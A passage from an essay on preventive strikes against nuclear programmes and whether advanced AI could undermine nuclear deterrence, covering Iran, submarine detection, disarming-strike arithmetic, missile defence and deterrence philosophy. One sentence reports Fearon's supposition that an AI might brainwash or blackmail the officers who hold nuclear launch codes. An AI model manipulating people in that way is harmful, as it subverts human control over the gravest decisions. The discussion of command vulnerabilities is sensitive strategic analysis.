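Iran was a harder target. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, predicted that an attack was less likely than the press implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that an attack would do much good, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the scientists to rebuild. Their prediction held until 2025, the year after Israel and Iran began striking each other openly. Their doubts about what an attack would achieve look largely right.

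Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Nine days later American forces hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The stated purpose was to keep Iran from getting a bomb. In the White House's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025), the Israel Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the strikes had set Iran back by many years, and that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. But Iran appears to have kept a large stock of this material.

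On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*, puts preventing an Iranian bomb first among President Trump's reasons. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. Iran responded in part by attacking ships and claiming control of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in early December that the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes.

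The war has damaged Iran's nuclear buildings more than its ability to make a bomb. In February the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Jakes reports that this would be enough for nine or ten bombs within a few weeks of further processing. According to Jakes, officials and experts thought in August that the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), judged the delay significant but thought Iran still had what it needed to rebuild. Satellite images described in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* showed repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain but none at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan.

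Outsiders also know less than they did before the first strikes, because Iran has kept inspectors away from its most sensitive sites. AP's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) describes a confidential June report in which the agency admitted that it had no information on the uranium stockpile. According to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), inspectors in November did not know exactly where an underground plant at Isfahan was or whether it held any nuclear material.

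### What the statistics add

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected all the cases they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Their statistical analysis found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they had a history of violent conflict with the target, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states had divergent foreign policy interests.

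For violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the original data and code. The positive coefficient means that past conflict goes with a higher risk, and because it is nearly three times its standard error, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, since anything from about 0.9 to 4.8 would fit the data reasonably well.

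Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that fear of international condemnation did not seem to either. The war on Iran fits this finding, since the danger to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz was well known beforehand. The cases of restraint fit it less well. Fuhrmann concludes in a survey that the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe, and that India gave up plans in the 1980s to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. With so few attacks to study, a statistical test could easily miss a real deterrent effect. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the finding doesn't show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks.

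### Did attacks delay the bomb or speed it up?

Some attacks delayed a rival's nuclear programme. In November 1943, Allied bombers hit the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear programme and set production back by a few months. As far as anyone knows, Syria has not rebuilt its bombed reactor.

The effect of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is disputed. The raid destroyed the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme, and afterwards France refused to help Iraq further. But Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into enriching uranium in secret. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from Iraqi sources, concluded that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, it missed some nuclear plants because it did not know they existed. The programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in that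 war and years of inspections. Without the raid, Iraq might have had a reactor capable of making plutonium, but French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it.

It is too early to say whether the attacks on Iran have made its leaders more determined to have a bomb, a question Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) raised in September. The June 2025 strikes eased the attackers' fear only briefly, since they were at war with Iran eight months later. The deal with North Korea, though flawed, froze plutonium production for about eight years.

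The raids on Iraq and Syria came early, while each country still depended on a single site. In Bas and Coe's model, though, governments prefer to wait until a programme is nearly finished before attacking. By then it has usually spread to more places, some of them secret, so an attack is less likely to work.

### Has anyone attacked a rival that could answer with nuclear weapons?

No state has launched a preventive attack on the weapons programme of a rival that could reply with nuclear weapons. Iraq came closest when it fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, during the 1991 Gulf War, but the missiles came nowhere near the target. Iraq was already under heavy bombardment and hoped to draw Israel into the war, so this was hardly an attempt to stop a rival from growing stronger. Still, Israel's nuclear weapons did not deter Iraq from attacking. Russia's did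 not deter Ukraine, which was already fighting a Russian invasion, from using drones to destroy nuclear-capable bombers at Russian air bases in June 2025. States at war with a nuclear power sometimes attack its nuclear forces, perhaps because they doubt that it will respond to a limited attack with nuclear weapons.

There are also few cases of restraint. Fuhrmann lists only three where a government, or influential people in one, wanted to strike a nuclear-armed state's facilities but no strike followed: some Americans against the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union against China in 1969, and Libya against Israel after the Osirak raid. Even if each case had a 50% chance of ending in an attack, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none did. Libya also could not find a partner to help it.

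The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it tested an atomic bomb in 1949, or China before it tested one in 1964. In each case, the United States expected an attack to start a large conventional war, and it was not sure that stopping the bomb was worth one. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain this restraint, because neither rival had the bomb yet.

### How far the record applies to AI

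Attackers could avoid nuclear retaliation by striking before the target had a bomb. The United States and China have both had nuclear weapons for decades, so neither has that option in an AI race. Unless the attacker could disarm its rival first, even an early attack on a data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power. The record on this point is reassuring, but only to a limited degree because it is short.

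Other differences are less reassuring. Rusk could accept a Chinese bomb because the United States would still be able to destroy China, and the Americans and Soviets each came to rely on being able to retaliate. When a second state got the bomb, the two sides became more equal. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, it would make them less equal, and waiting would not leave the slower state with a deterrent of its own. Some dire predictions about the bomb were wrong, including Russell's that the world would have to choose between war and submission. A government might therefore discount similar warnings about AI, but it would have to be confident that the two technologies were alike.

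The attackers in the nuclear cases were also much stronger than their targets. Israel and the United States could fly over Iraq, Syria and Iran and expect most of their aircraft to come back. In AI, the state with most to fear may be the one that is behind, currently China, and it would be attacking a country with a larger nuclear arsenal. The country that is ahead could be tempted too, as Kennedy was when he tried to stop China from getting the bomb. The risk of an attack between the United States and China looks high on Fuhrmann and Kreps's risk factors. The two countries fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, their interests diverge widely, and China is an autocracy, which in Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis raises the risk of an American attack on China more than the reverse. But those factors come from attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so they may be more useful for predicting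 which governments will discuss an attack than which will order one.

Most advanced AI is a commercial product, but that alone would not protect it. Osirak was formally a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian nuclear power station at Bushehr while it was still under construction. The greater obstacle to an attack is that there is no single building to destroy. Several companies in each country train leading models, and they can copy a finished model to another site far more easily than Iran could move half a ton of uranium. An attack would also hurt banks, hospitals and foreign firms that rent the same computers, possibly including firms in the attacker's own country. A secret government project that put the best researchers and most of the chips in one place would be easier to hit. It would also look much more like a weapons programme, so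 a state that concentrated its AI work under military guard to protect it might make an attack more likely.

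## Whether advanced AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation

Some writers think advanced AI will be able to stop nuclear retaliation, which would make an attack on an American or Chinese AI project much safer for the attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military power that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also make their nuclear weapons useless and impose whatever terms it wanted on them.

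A state could try to prevent nuclear retaliation by destroying its rival's weapons before launch, cutting them off from the leaders who order their use, or shooting down the missiles in flight. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, discussed all three methods in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, though perhaps with some dangerous periods. Fearon is more confident. He argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), an essay in Kreps and colleagues, that AI is unlikely to make any state sure it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power.

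### Finding and destroying the weapons

A disarming first strike, which strategists also call "splendid", destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Missile silos are the easiest targets to find because they don't move. Destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and its crew can fire quickly, but missiles are becoming more accurate and can arrive with little warning. A submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes (Pimpale 2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*). The United States therefore relies heavily on submarines, and Russia and China also use missiles carried on large trucks.

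Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and almost every other signal except sound. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds more noise every year. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that found all but one would still face nuclear retaliation.

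AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and from satellites that look for a submarine's wake. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the sensors found. Most recent research casts doubt on whether this would be enough. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined technologies expected to expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and new kinds of sonar. He found that only using AI to process the sounds picked up by passive sonar would improve detection. He expects the gain to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

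In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) also expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years, mainly because a state can install and maintain sensors far more easily near its own coast than in distant or hostile waters. He therefore expects new sensors to help a state protect its own submarines before they help it hunt another state's.

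American submarines are very quiet and can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier for American ones to detect, so they stay close to home in areas that aircraft, ships and mines can defend. An American search for them would therefore cover less water but be more dangerous. The United States also had about 50 attack submarines to send in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. From the 1960s to the 1980s it successfully tracked many Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy says this tracking never came close to making a disarming strike possible, but it does show that a nuclear power can be slow to fix a weakness in its submarine force.

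China is developing its own tracking network. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US commission in February that it would link sensors on the seabed, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and use AI to combine their data. The network is still at the research and prototype stage. He thinks the difficulty of communicating under water makes a transparent ocean, where submarines cannot hide, unlikely, but he sees a growing threat to American submarines near China. Asia Times reports a claim in Chinese articles that such a system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent, though two analysts at a British defence institute attach serious caveats to it. Even at 5 per cent, an attacker could not rule out retaliation. If ten missile submarines were at sea and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at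 least one did.

AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China drives its launchers through Beijing in parades, where anyone can photograph them. A program trained on such pictures could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. If that area were small enough, the attacker could bombard all of it with nuclear warheads without knowing exactly where the trucks were.

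The defender has some cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers, hiding the real ones in tunnels and moving them at night or under cloud. It could also shoot down satellites in a crisis, though that would be provocative. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale gives these measures less weight because radar satellites work in darkness and through cloud, and a large enough fleet could watch the whole world almost continuously. He also expects AI to make such satellites much cheaper. But the attacker would still have to distinguish launchers from good decoys in the radar images.

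### Geist's argument from computational limits

In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND Corporation researcher Edward Geist disputes the idea that a better computer with more sensors would eventually be able to tell missile launchers from decoys. American generals have made similar predictions. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force said that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and missile trucks are still hard to find.

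*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) sets out Geist's two reasons, one of which is that the data may be wrong. Sensors break and enemies plant false information, so a computer needs some theory of which reports to ignore, and it cannot get a trustworthy theory from those same reports.

The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many different arrangements of the enemy's forces could produce the same sensor readings. Suppose satellites spot 300 vehicles, each of which may be a launcher or a dummy. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A good program would not check them one at a time, and many large problems have quick solutions. But the program has to finish before the vehicles move. Geist claims that the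 hardest problems of this kind have no quick solution, and that adding data can increase the work faster than anyone can add computers.

Lin admires the book but has two reservations. Geist's result applies to the worst possible case, and real battlefields may usually be easier. An approximate answer may also take far less computing than a perfect one. These points matter less for a disarming strike than for ordinary war, where a commander who finds most of the enemy's tanks has done well. The defender against a disarming strike will try to create the worst case, and a nearly correct answer may miss a submarine. However, an attacker with plenty of warheads could hit every suspicious truck without working out which were decoys. Geist's argument would then depend on whether decoys cost less than the warheads needed to destroy them.

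Geist also thinks AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of a "fog of war machine", an AI that makes deception more effective. The defender has an advantage because it can test decoys against its own launchers, while the attacker has to guess what the defender has prepared.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

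Fearon's main point is that sensors, missiles, software and people would all have to perform thousands of steps correctly on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse an attack on the real enemy. He doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

Destroying every warhead in a large arsenal is difficult even if each one is very likely to be destroyed. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and an attack destroys each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average, 3 warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the attacker faces about a 95 per cent chance that at least one is left.

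| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Many warheads share a submarine or a missile, so their chances of survival are not independent. Suppose the 300 warheads sit on 30 vehicles, ten on each, and the attack destroys each vehicle with probability 0.99. The average number of surviving warheads is still 3, but the chance that none survives rises from 5 per cent to 74 per cent. If any vehicle survives, at least ten warheads remain. A state worried about a disarming strike therefore has reason to spread its weapons out.

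The chance of success an attacker needs depends on what it expects if it does nothing. The state in the earlier example, which would accept losses of up to 13 from a war to avoid certain subjugation, would risk retaliation that caused losses of 50 if it put the chance of retaliation below 26 per cent and expected no other losses. The 99.9 per cent row of the table just meets that standard. A desperate government might therefore attack without the near certainty that a comfortable one would want. Fearon and Winter-Levy often write as though any attacker would want near certainty.

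The number of warheads that survive a first strike may matter too. Many academics hold that a disarming strike is pointless if even a few warheads are likely to get through, because losing a few cities would be a catastrophe. American policy, however, has long rested on damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as much better than losing 20. On that view, an AI that could destroy nine-tenths of an enemy's weapons would be worth having even though it could not prevent retaliation. Rodriguez, who interviewed Lalwani and Winter-Levy, found this fairly persuasive because an attack with five weapons is so different from an attack with 300, though destroying nine-tenths of 300 warheads would still leave 30.

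### Disabling command and communications

A surviving warhead can't be used to retaliate if nobody can order its launch. Suppose the attacker also has a 90 per cent chance of cutting the victim's leaders off from all their nuclear forces. The chance of escaping retaliation rises from 5 per cent to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 90 per cent. A single failure that affects every weapon at once therefore helps the attacker far more than any likely improvement in accuracy. Accuracy then barely affects the chance of escaping retaliation, since an attacker that destroyed no warheads would still escape 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent of cases, however, that attacker would face all 300 warheads.

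The calculation assumes that the failure lasts, but Fearon expects it to be temporary because engineers would restore the links or crews would find another way to get orders. The attacker would have to use the delay to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Winter-Levy also sees a cyberattack mainly as a way to gain time while other forces hunt for submarines and trucks.

A single failure that affects many strikes can hurt the attacker as well. Suppose one AI system picks all the targets, with a 10 per cent chance that a flaw in it makes half the strikes miss. The average number of surviving warheads then rises from 3 to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 150, or about 18. An attacker that relied entirely on one very capable system would run this risk and could not test for it in advance.

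Nuclear powers have tried hard to avoid a single point of failure. The American command system has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI does not help much against such a bunker, since the difficulty is destroying it rather than finding it.

The threat of nuclear retaliation still has weak points. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that, as far as the public knows, only the American president can order a nuclear launch. An AI-guided drone that killed the president could cause confusion until a successor took charge. The United States could reduce this danger by letting more people order a launch, but that would make an unauthorised launch more likely.

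Some countries have also made it possible to retaliate after their leaders are killed. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were gone. Even with these arrangements, people may still have to decide whether to retaliate.

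Cyberattack is the hardest part to judge, and Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command. AI has quickly become better at hacking, which led Anthropic to restrict access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure how much the model helped in finding them. Pimpale cites Mythos as evidence that AI could confuse or delay an early-warning system, though he doubts that anyone could take one over completely.

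Unlike ordinary software, a military command network is secret, and parts of it have no connection to the outside world. An intruder would probably need to stay inside undetected for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might see it as the start of a nuclear attack. The intruder also could not test its malware on the real network, so it would have to use a copy, which would be only as accurate as its spies' information. Meanwhile, the defender could use AI to look for and fix the flaws that the intruder hoped to exploit.

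Fearon recommends isolating nuclear networks more strictly and sending orders with random codes printed on paper, which no computer can steal from a distance. He admits that this would fail if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who hold the codes. His only answer is that a country whose officers and leaders were under an enemy's control would have more serious problems than the security of its missiles.

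### Missile defence

Missile defence would have to find and destroy hundreds of objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within 30 minutes of launch. Israel's Iron Dome is not comparable because it protects small areas from short-range rockets. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a system under discussion in Washington might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop Russia's.

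AI could improve missile defence by predicting a missile's path more accurately, telling warheads from decoys and helping engineers design lighter interceptors. The other side could respond by changing how its decoys behave in tests that foreign sensors observe, so that an AI trained on those tests would misidentify decoys in a real attack. It could also build missiles that manoeuvre in flight, or fire too many at once for the defence to handle.

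Even a perfect missile defense would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or launch underwater drones from merchant ships near a port. Ukraine did something similar with conventional weapons when it hid drones deep inside Russia before its 2025 attack on Russian bombers. These methods are dangerous for everyone, since a hidden bomb is easier to lose or set off by mistake than one in a silo.

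Pimpale makes the most detailed recent case that AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. He argues that missile defence has failed mainly because it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. He expects AI to do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing weapons by the mid-2030s, cutting their cost to a tenth for the country that leads in AI. That country could then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. The United States considered orbital interceptors in the 1980s and is pursuing them again in its Golden Dome programme.

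Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller change. They come from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend between about half and two-thirds of their money on research and administration and the rest on making and launching rockets. If AI reduced the cost of research and administration to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, materials, parts and factory work would also have to become several times cheaper. Pimpale thinks they might, because much of the price of a specialised part pays for design and testing. Even then, a $10 million interceptor would still cost as much as the missile, and the other side could respond with decoys that cost less than either.

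Missile defence looks more useful after a first strike, because interceptors that would be hopeless against a full arsenal might cope with the few warheads that survive. In the example with 300 warheads and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, 3 survive on average. If interceptors then stop each survivor with probability 0.9, the chance that none reaches its target rises from 5 per cent to 74 per cent. This is why a country can find its rival's missile defence threatening even when the rival says it is meant to stop North Korean missiles.

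### Fearon's auction

Even if some retaliation remains possible, AI could make a country much richer and better armed than its rivals. Fearon doubts that this would let the country dominate another nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually won. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding after it has lost on the battlefield, and it may win if it cares more about what is at stake.

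His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to be safe. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion very dangerous, and the United States, despite its wealth, has not persuaded it to give them up. By the same reasoning, a country whose economy grew enormously because of AI still could not march into Beijing or Washington.

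Nuclear threats protect a state's interests only where it cares enough to run a high risk of nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib think a country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but might lose most of its influence elsewhere. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If AI lets one side destroy most of the other's weapons, that side would also gain an advantage in a standoff, because it would suffer less in a nuclear war and could therefore take greater risks. The other country would have reason to fear this advantage, but Winter-Levy notes that supporters of damage limitation cite it as an argument in favour of their approach.

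### Could a superintelligence find another way?

These arguments all concern methods that people can already imagine, but a superintelligence might find one that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons and compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. According to Goldstein and Salib, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

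Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. Someone making the argument cannot lose it, because they can invent a new AI power after every answer. In the exchange Fearon imagines, if AI can break into command networks, the defender disconnects them. If AI can build a perfect missile shield, the defender smuggles its bombs in. If AI can detect all smuggling, Fearon replies only, "That would really be something."

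He adds that such reasoning gives no sensible guidance. If AI might do anything that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with godlike power. Goldstein and Salib agree that writers should not assume an AI can do whatever the argument needs, but they think underrating AI is an even more common mistake.

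Fearon's reply shows that we cannot base a policy on imagining unlimited powers, but not that the ability to retaliate is safe from advanced AI. A government could reasonably put the chance that superintelligence would find a way to disarm its enemies at perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, and weigh that chance against others. But nobody has good evidence for choosing one number over another, and a frightened government could choose whichever number justified what it already wanted to do.

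Some limits would apply to any intelligence. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes for a missile, an AI that cannot observe the coin cannot know the result, though it may see the missile after launch. However intelligent an AI is, people or machines still have to build and launch satellites, and armed forces have to learn how to use them.

These delays suggest that new software could create dangers sooner than new hardware. A network of underwater sensors or a fleet of interceptors would take years to build, and rivals would see it coming. Better analysis of data that a state already collects, or a new way of breaking into computers, could arrive with a software update. Winter-Levy says what matters is how fast AI improves compared with how fast rivals adapt. A very fast intelligence explosion could outrun their countermeasures for a while. He still expects governments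 to act slowly on a breakthrough, because they would have to test it, change their war plans and persuade themselves that it worked.

### Capability, confidence and fear

A first strike might be able to succeed without any leader knowing that it would. Lalwani asks us to imagine a president being told that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to launch hundreds of warheads based on a claim nobody could test. Most presidents would probably hesitate. But a president might trust the AI too much on this question if it had been right about many other difficult ones, and a leader who already believed the country was doomed would be easier to persuade.

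The rival's fear may not match the attacker's real capability or the attacker's confidence in it. A secret improvement in software might expose submarines or missile trucks while their owner still felt safe. The rival might also fear a capability that the attacker lacks. Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes an adversary is close to neutralising its deterrent.

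*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk countries take when they bring AI into nuclear systems. A country can take time to check an alarm if it trusts its submarines to survive an attack, but if it doubts them, it may decide to launch on warning, firing when its sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. It may also let junior commanders fire, or keep its missile trucks constantly on the move. Each step makes a disarming strike harder and an accident more likely. Pimpale expects countries to start taking such steps well before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors he describes.

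Fearon considers a planned disarming strike unlikely, even if AI makes it more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side thinks the other may be about to fire. A small advantage from going first matters much more in such a crisis, because waiting no longer looks safe. The resulting attack would be preemptive rather than preventive, even if fear of a rival's future AI capabilities had caused the crisis.

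The prospect of losing its deterrent gives a state that is behind in AI a reason to act early, while it can still threaten retaliation. But if China, for example, attacked early, it would still face American submarines that it could not find. Building more decoys and quieter submarines would reduce China's fear of losing its deterrent at much less risk, provided it had time to build them.

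## Why a state that has already lost would retaliate

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack don't deter an attacker who expects their owner not to fire them. A state that loses an AI race may still have its whole arsenal but no good reason to use it, and its rival can work this out in advance.

### The empty threat

Suppose a rival can either hold back or act, for example by launching a nuclear strike or building superintelligence first. If it acts, the victim can submit or retaliate. The table shows how much each side gains or loses compared with what it would have if the rival held back.

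| | Rival | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Rival acts, victim submits | +4 | −20 |
| Rival acts, victim retaliates | −100 | −100 |

Once the rival has acted, the victim must choose between losing 20 by submitting and losing 100 by retaliating. A victim that cares only about what happens to itself will submit. The rival can foresee this, so it acts. It would hold back if it expected retaliation, since it would not risk losing 100 to gain 4. The argument would still hold if retaliation did the victim very little further harm, as might be the case after the loss of its cities, because the victim does better not to fire as long as firing back does it some harm and gains it nothing.

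The game also has an equilibrium in which the rival holds back because the victim plans to retaliate. The victim loses nothing by planning this, because the rival never acts, and neither side can gain by changing only its own plan. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test called subgame perfection, for which he later shared a Nobel prize, according to Econlib. Under this test, each player must be willing to follow its plan from every point the game could reach, including points nobody expects to reach. The victim's plan fails because the victim would abandon it as soon as the rival acted. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* describes such threats as "often empty".

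The philosopher Anthony Kenny argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that a country hearing such a threat must think that whoever made it is either mad or lying, so it is hard to see how the threat gives that country a reason to do anything.

All this assumes that the victim does not want revenge for its own sake. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, mentions the view that a rational agent cannot have senseless, destructive revenge as one of its ends. Real governments may not be rational in this sense.

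### Kavka, Gauthier and Lewis

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a country that can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. A bluff would probably fail because spies or leaks would expose it, but a real intention would very likely work. Retaliation would do at most about as much harm as the attack. If the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because it would be killing millions of innocent people.

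Kavka adds the premise that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, people should do whatever they expect will prevent the most harm. The country should therefore form the intention to retaliate, since this will probably prevent both the attack and the retaliation. So it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. An intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, but this one also matters because it frightens the enemy.

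Kavka argues that good and rational leaders would still be unable to form the intention to retaliate. Intending to do something takes more than saying the words, and these leaders know that they would have decisive reasons not to retaliate. They would first have to make themselves worse people, for instance by coming to care more about punishment than about innocent lives. Leaders who were already vengeful could form the intention easily, and Kavka thinks it could even be wrong for them to reform.

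Kavka's argument is weakest where it rules out bluffing. He admits that bluffing will usually be promising, so few real situations meet all his conditions. The argument also fits an AI race badly, even though the country in his example fears nuclear blackmail leading to world domination as well as nuclear attack. If a rival won the race without violence, nuclear retaliation would probably do far more harm than the victory had, and it is not obvious that winning would be unjust.

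According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions*, Kenny, by contrast, holds that threatening to use nuclear weapons is impermissible because using them is. This avoids the paradox but leaves Kavka's country open to an attack that a threat could have prevented.

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliation itself can be rational. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the steps:

1. It is rational to do what best serves one's aims.
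2. Forming the intention to retaliate best serves the country's aims, because it will probably prevent an attack. Forming it is therefore rational.
3. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
4. So retaliating must be rational too, even though it will do nothing but harm once the attack has come.

On this view leaders should choose the best policy and then stick to it, without asking again at every step what would be best.

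The problem is the step from intending to retaliate to actually retaliating. Mark Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh reports, grants that rational people act on the best policy but points out that the attack changes which policy is best. Being ready to retaliate may prevent an attack, but once the attack has happened it cannot prevent anything, and the best policy is not to retaliate. Leaders who foresee this cannot sincerely intend to retaliate. Gauthier answered that the leaders had already allowed for the chance that deterrence might fail when they chose their policy, so they should not count it again. But when they chose, they had a good chance of avoiding both the attack and the retaliation, and now they have none. MacIntosh also rejects Gauthier's argument. He thinks a rational country in this position should change what it wants, so that it really would prefer to retaliate.

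Gauthier later withdrew his defence of deterrence in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which compares threats with promises. A farmer who gets help with the harvest by promising to help in return is better off keeping that promise than if there had been no deal, but someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if they had never made it. Gauthier therefore allows for threats only as part of a policy that leaves the agent better off overall. Suppose a firm punishes every competitor that cuts prices. If the policy earns it 5 in each of nine markets and costs it 20 in a tenth, where a competitor ignores the threat, the firm is still 25 ahead. The loss from carrying out what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic threat" would exceed anything the whole policy could ever gain, and he concludes that a rational agent cannot sincerely make one.

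The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sides with Kavka. He argues that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so it can be right to form the intention and wrong to retaliate. Lewis accepts that someone who rightly became ready to commit a massacre would be a strange mixture of good and evil, and he sees no need for a single verdict on them.

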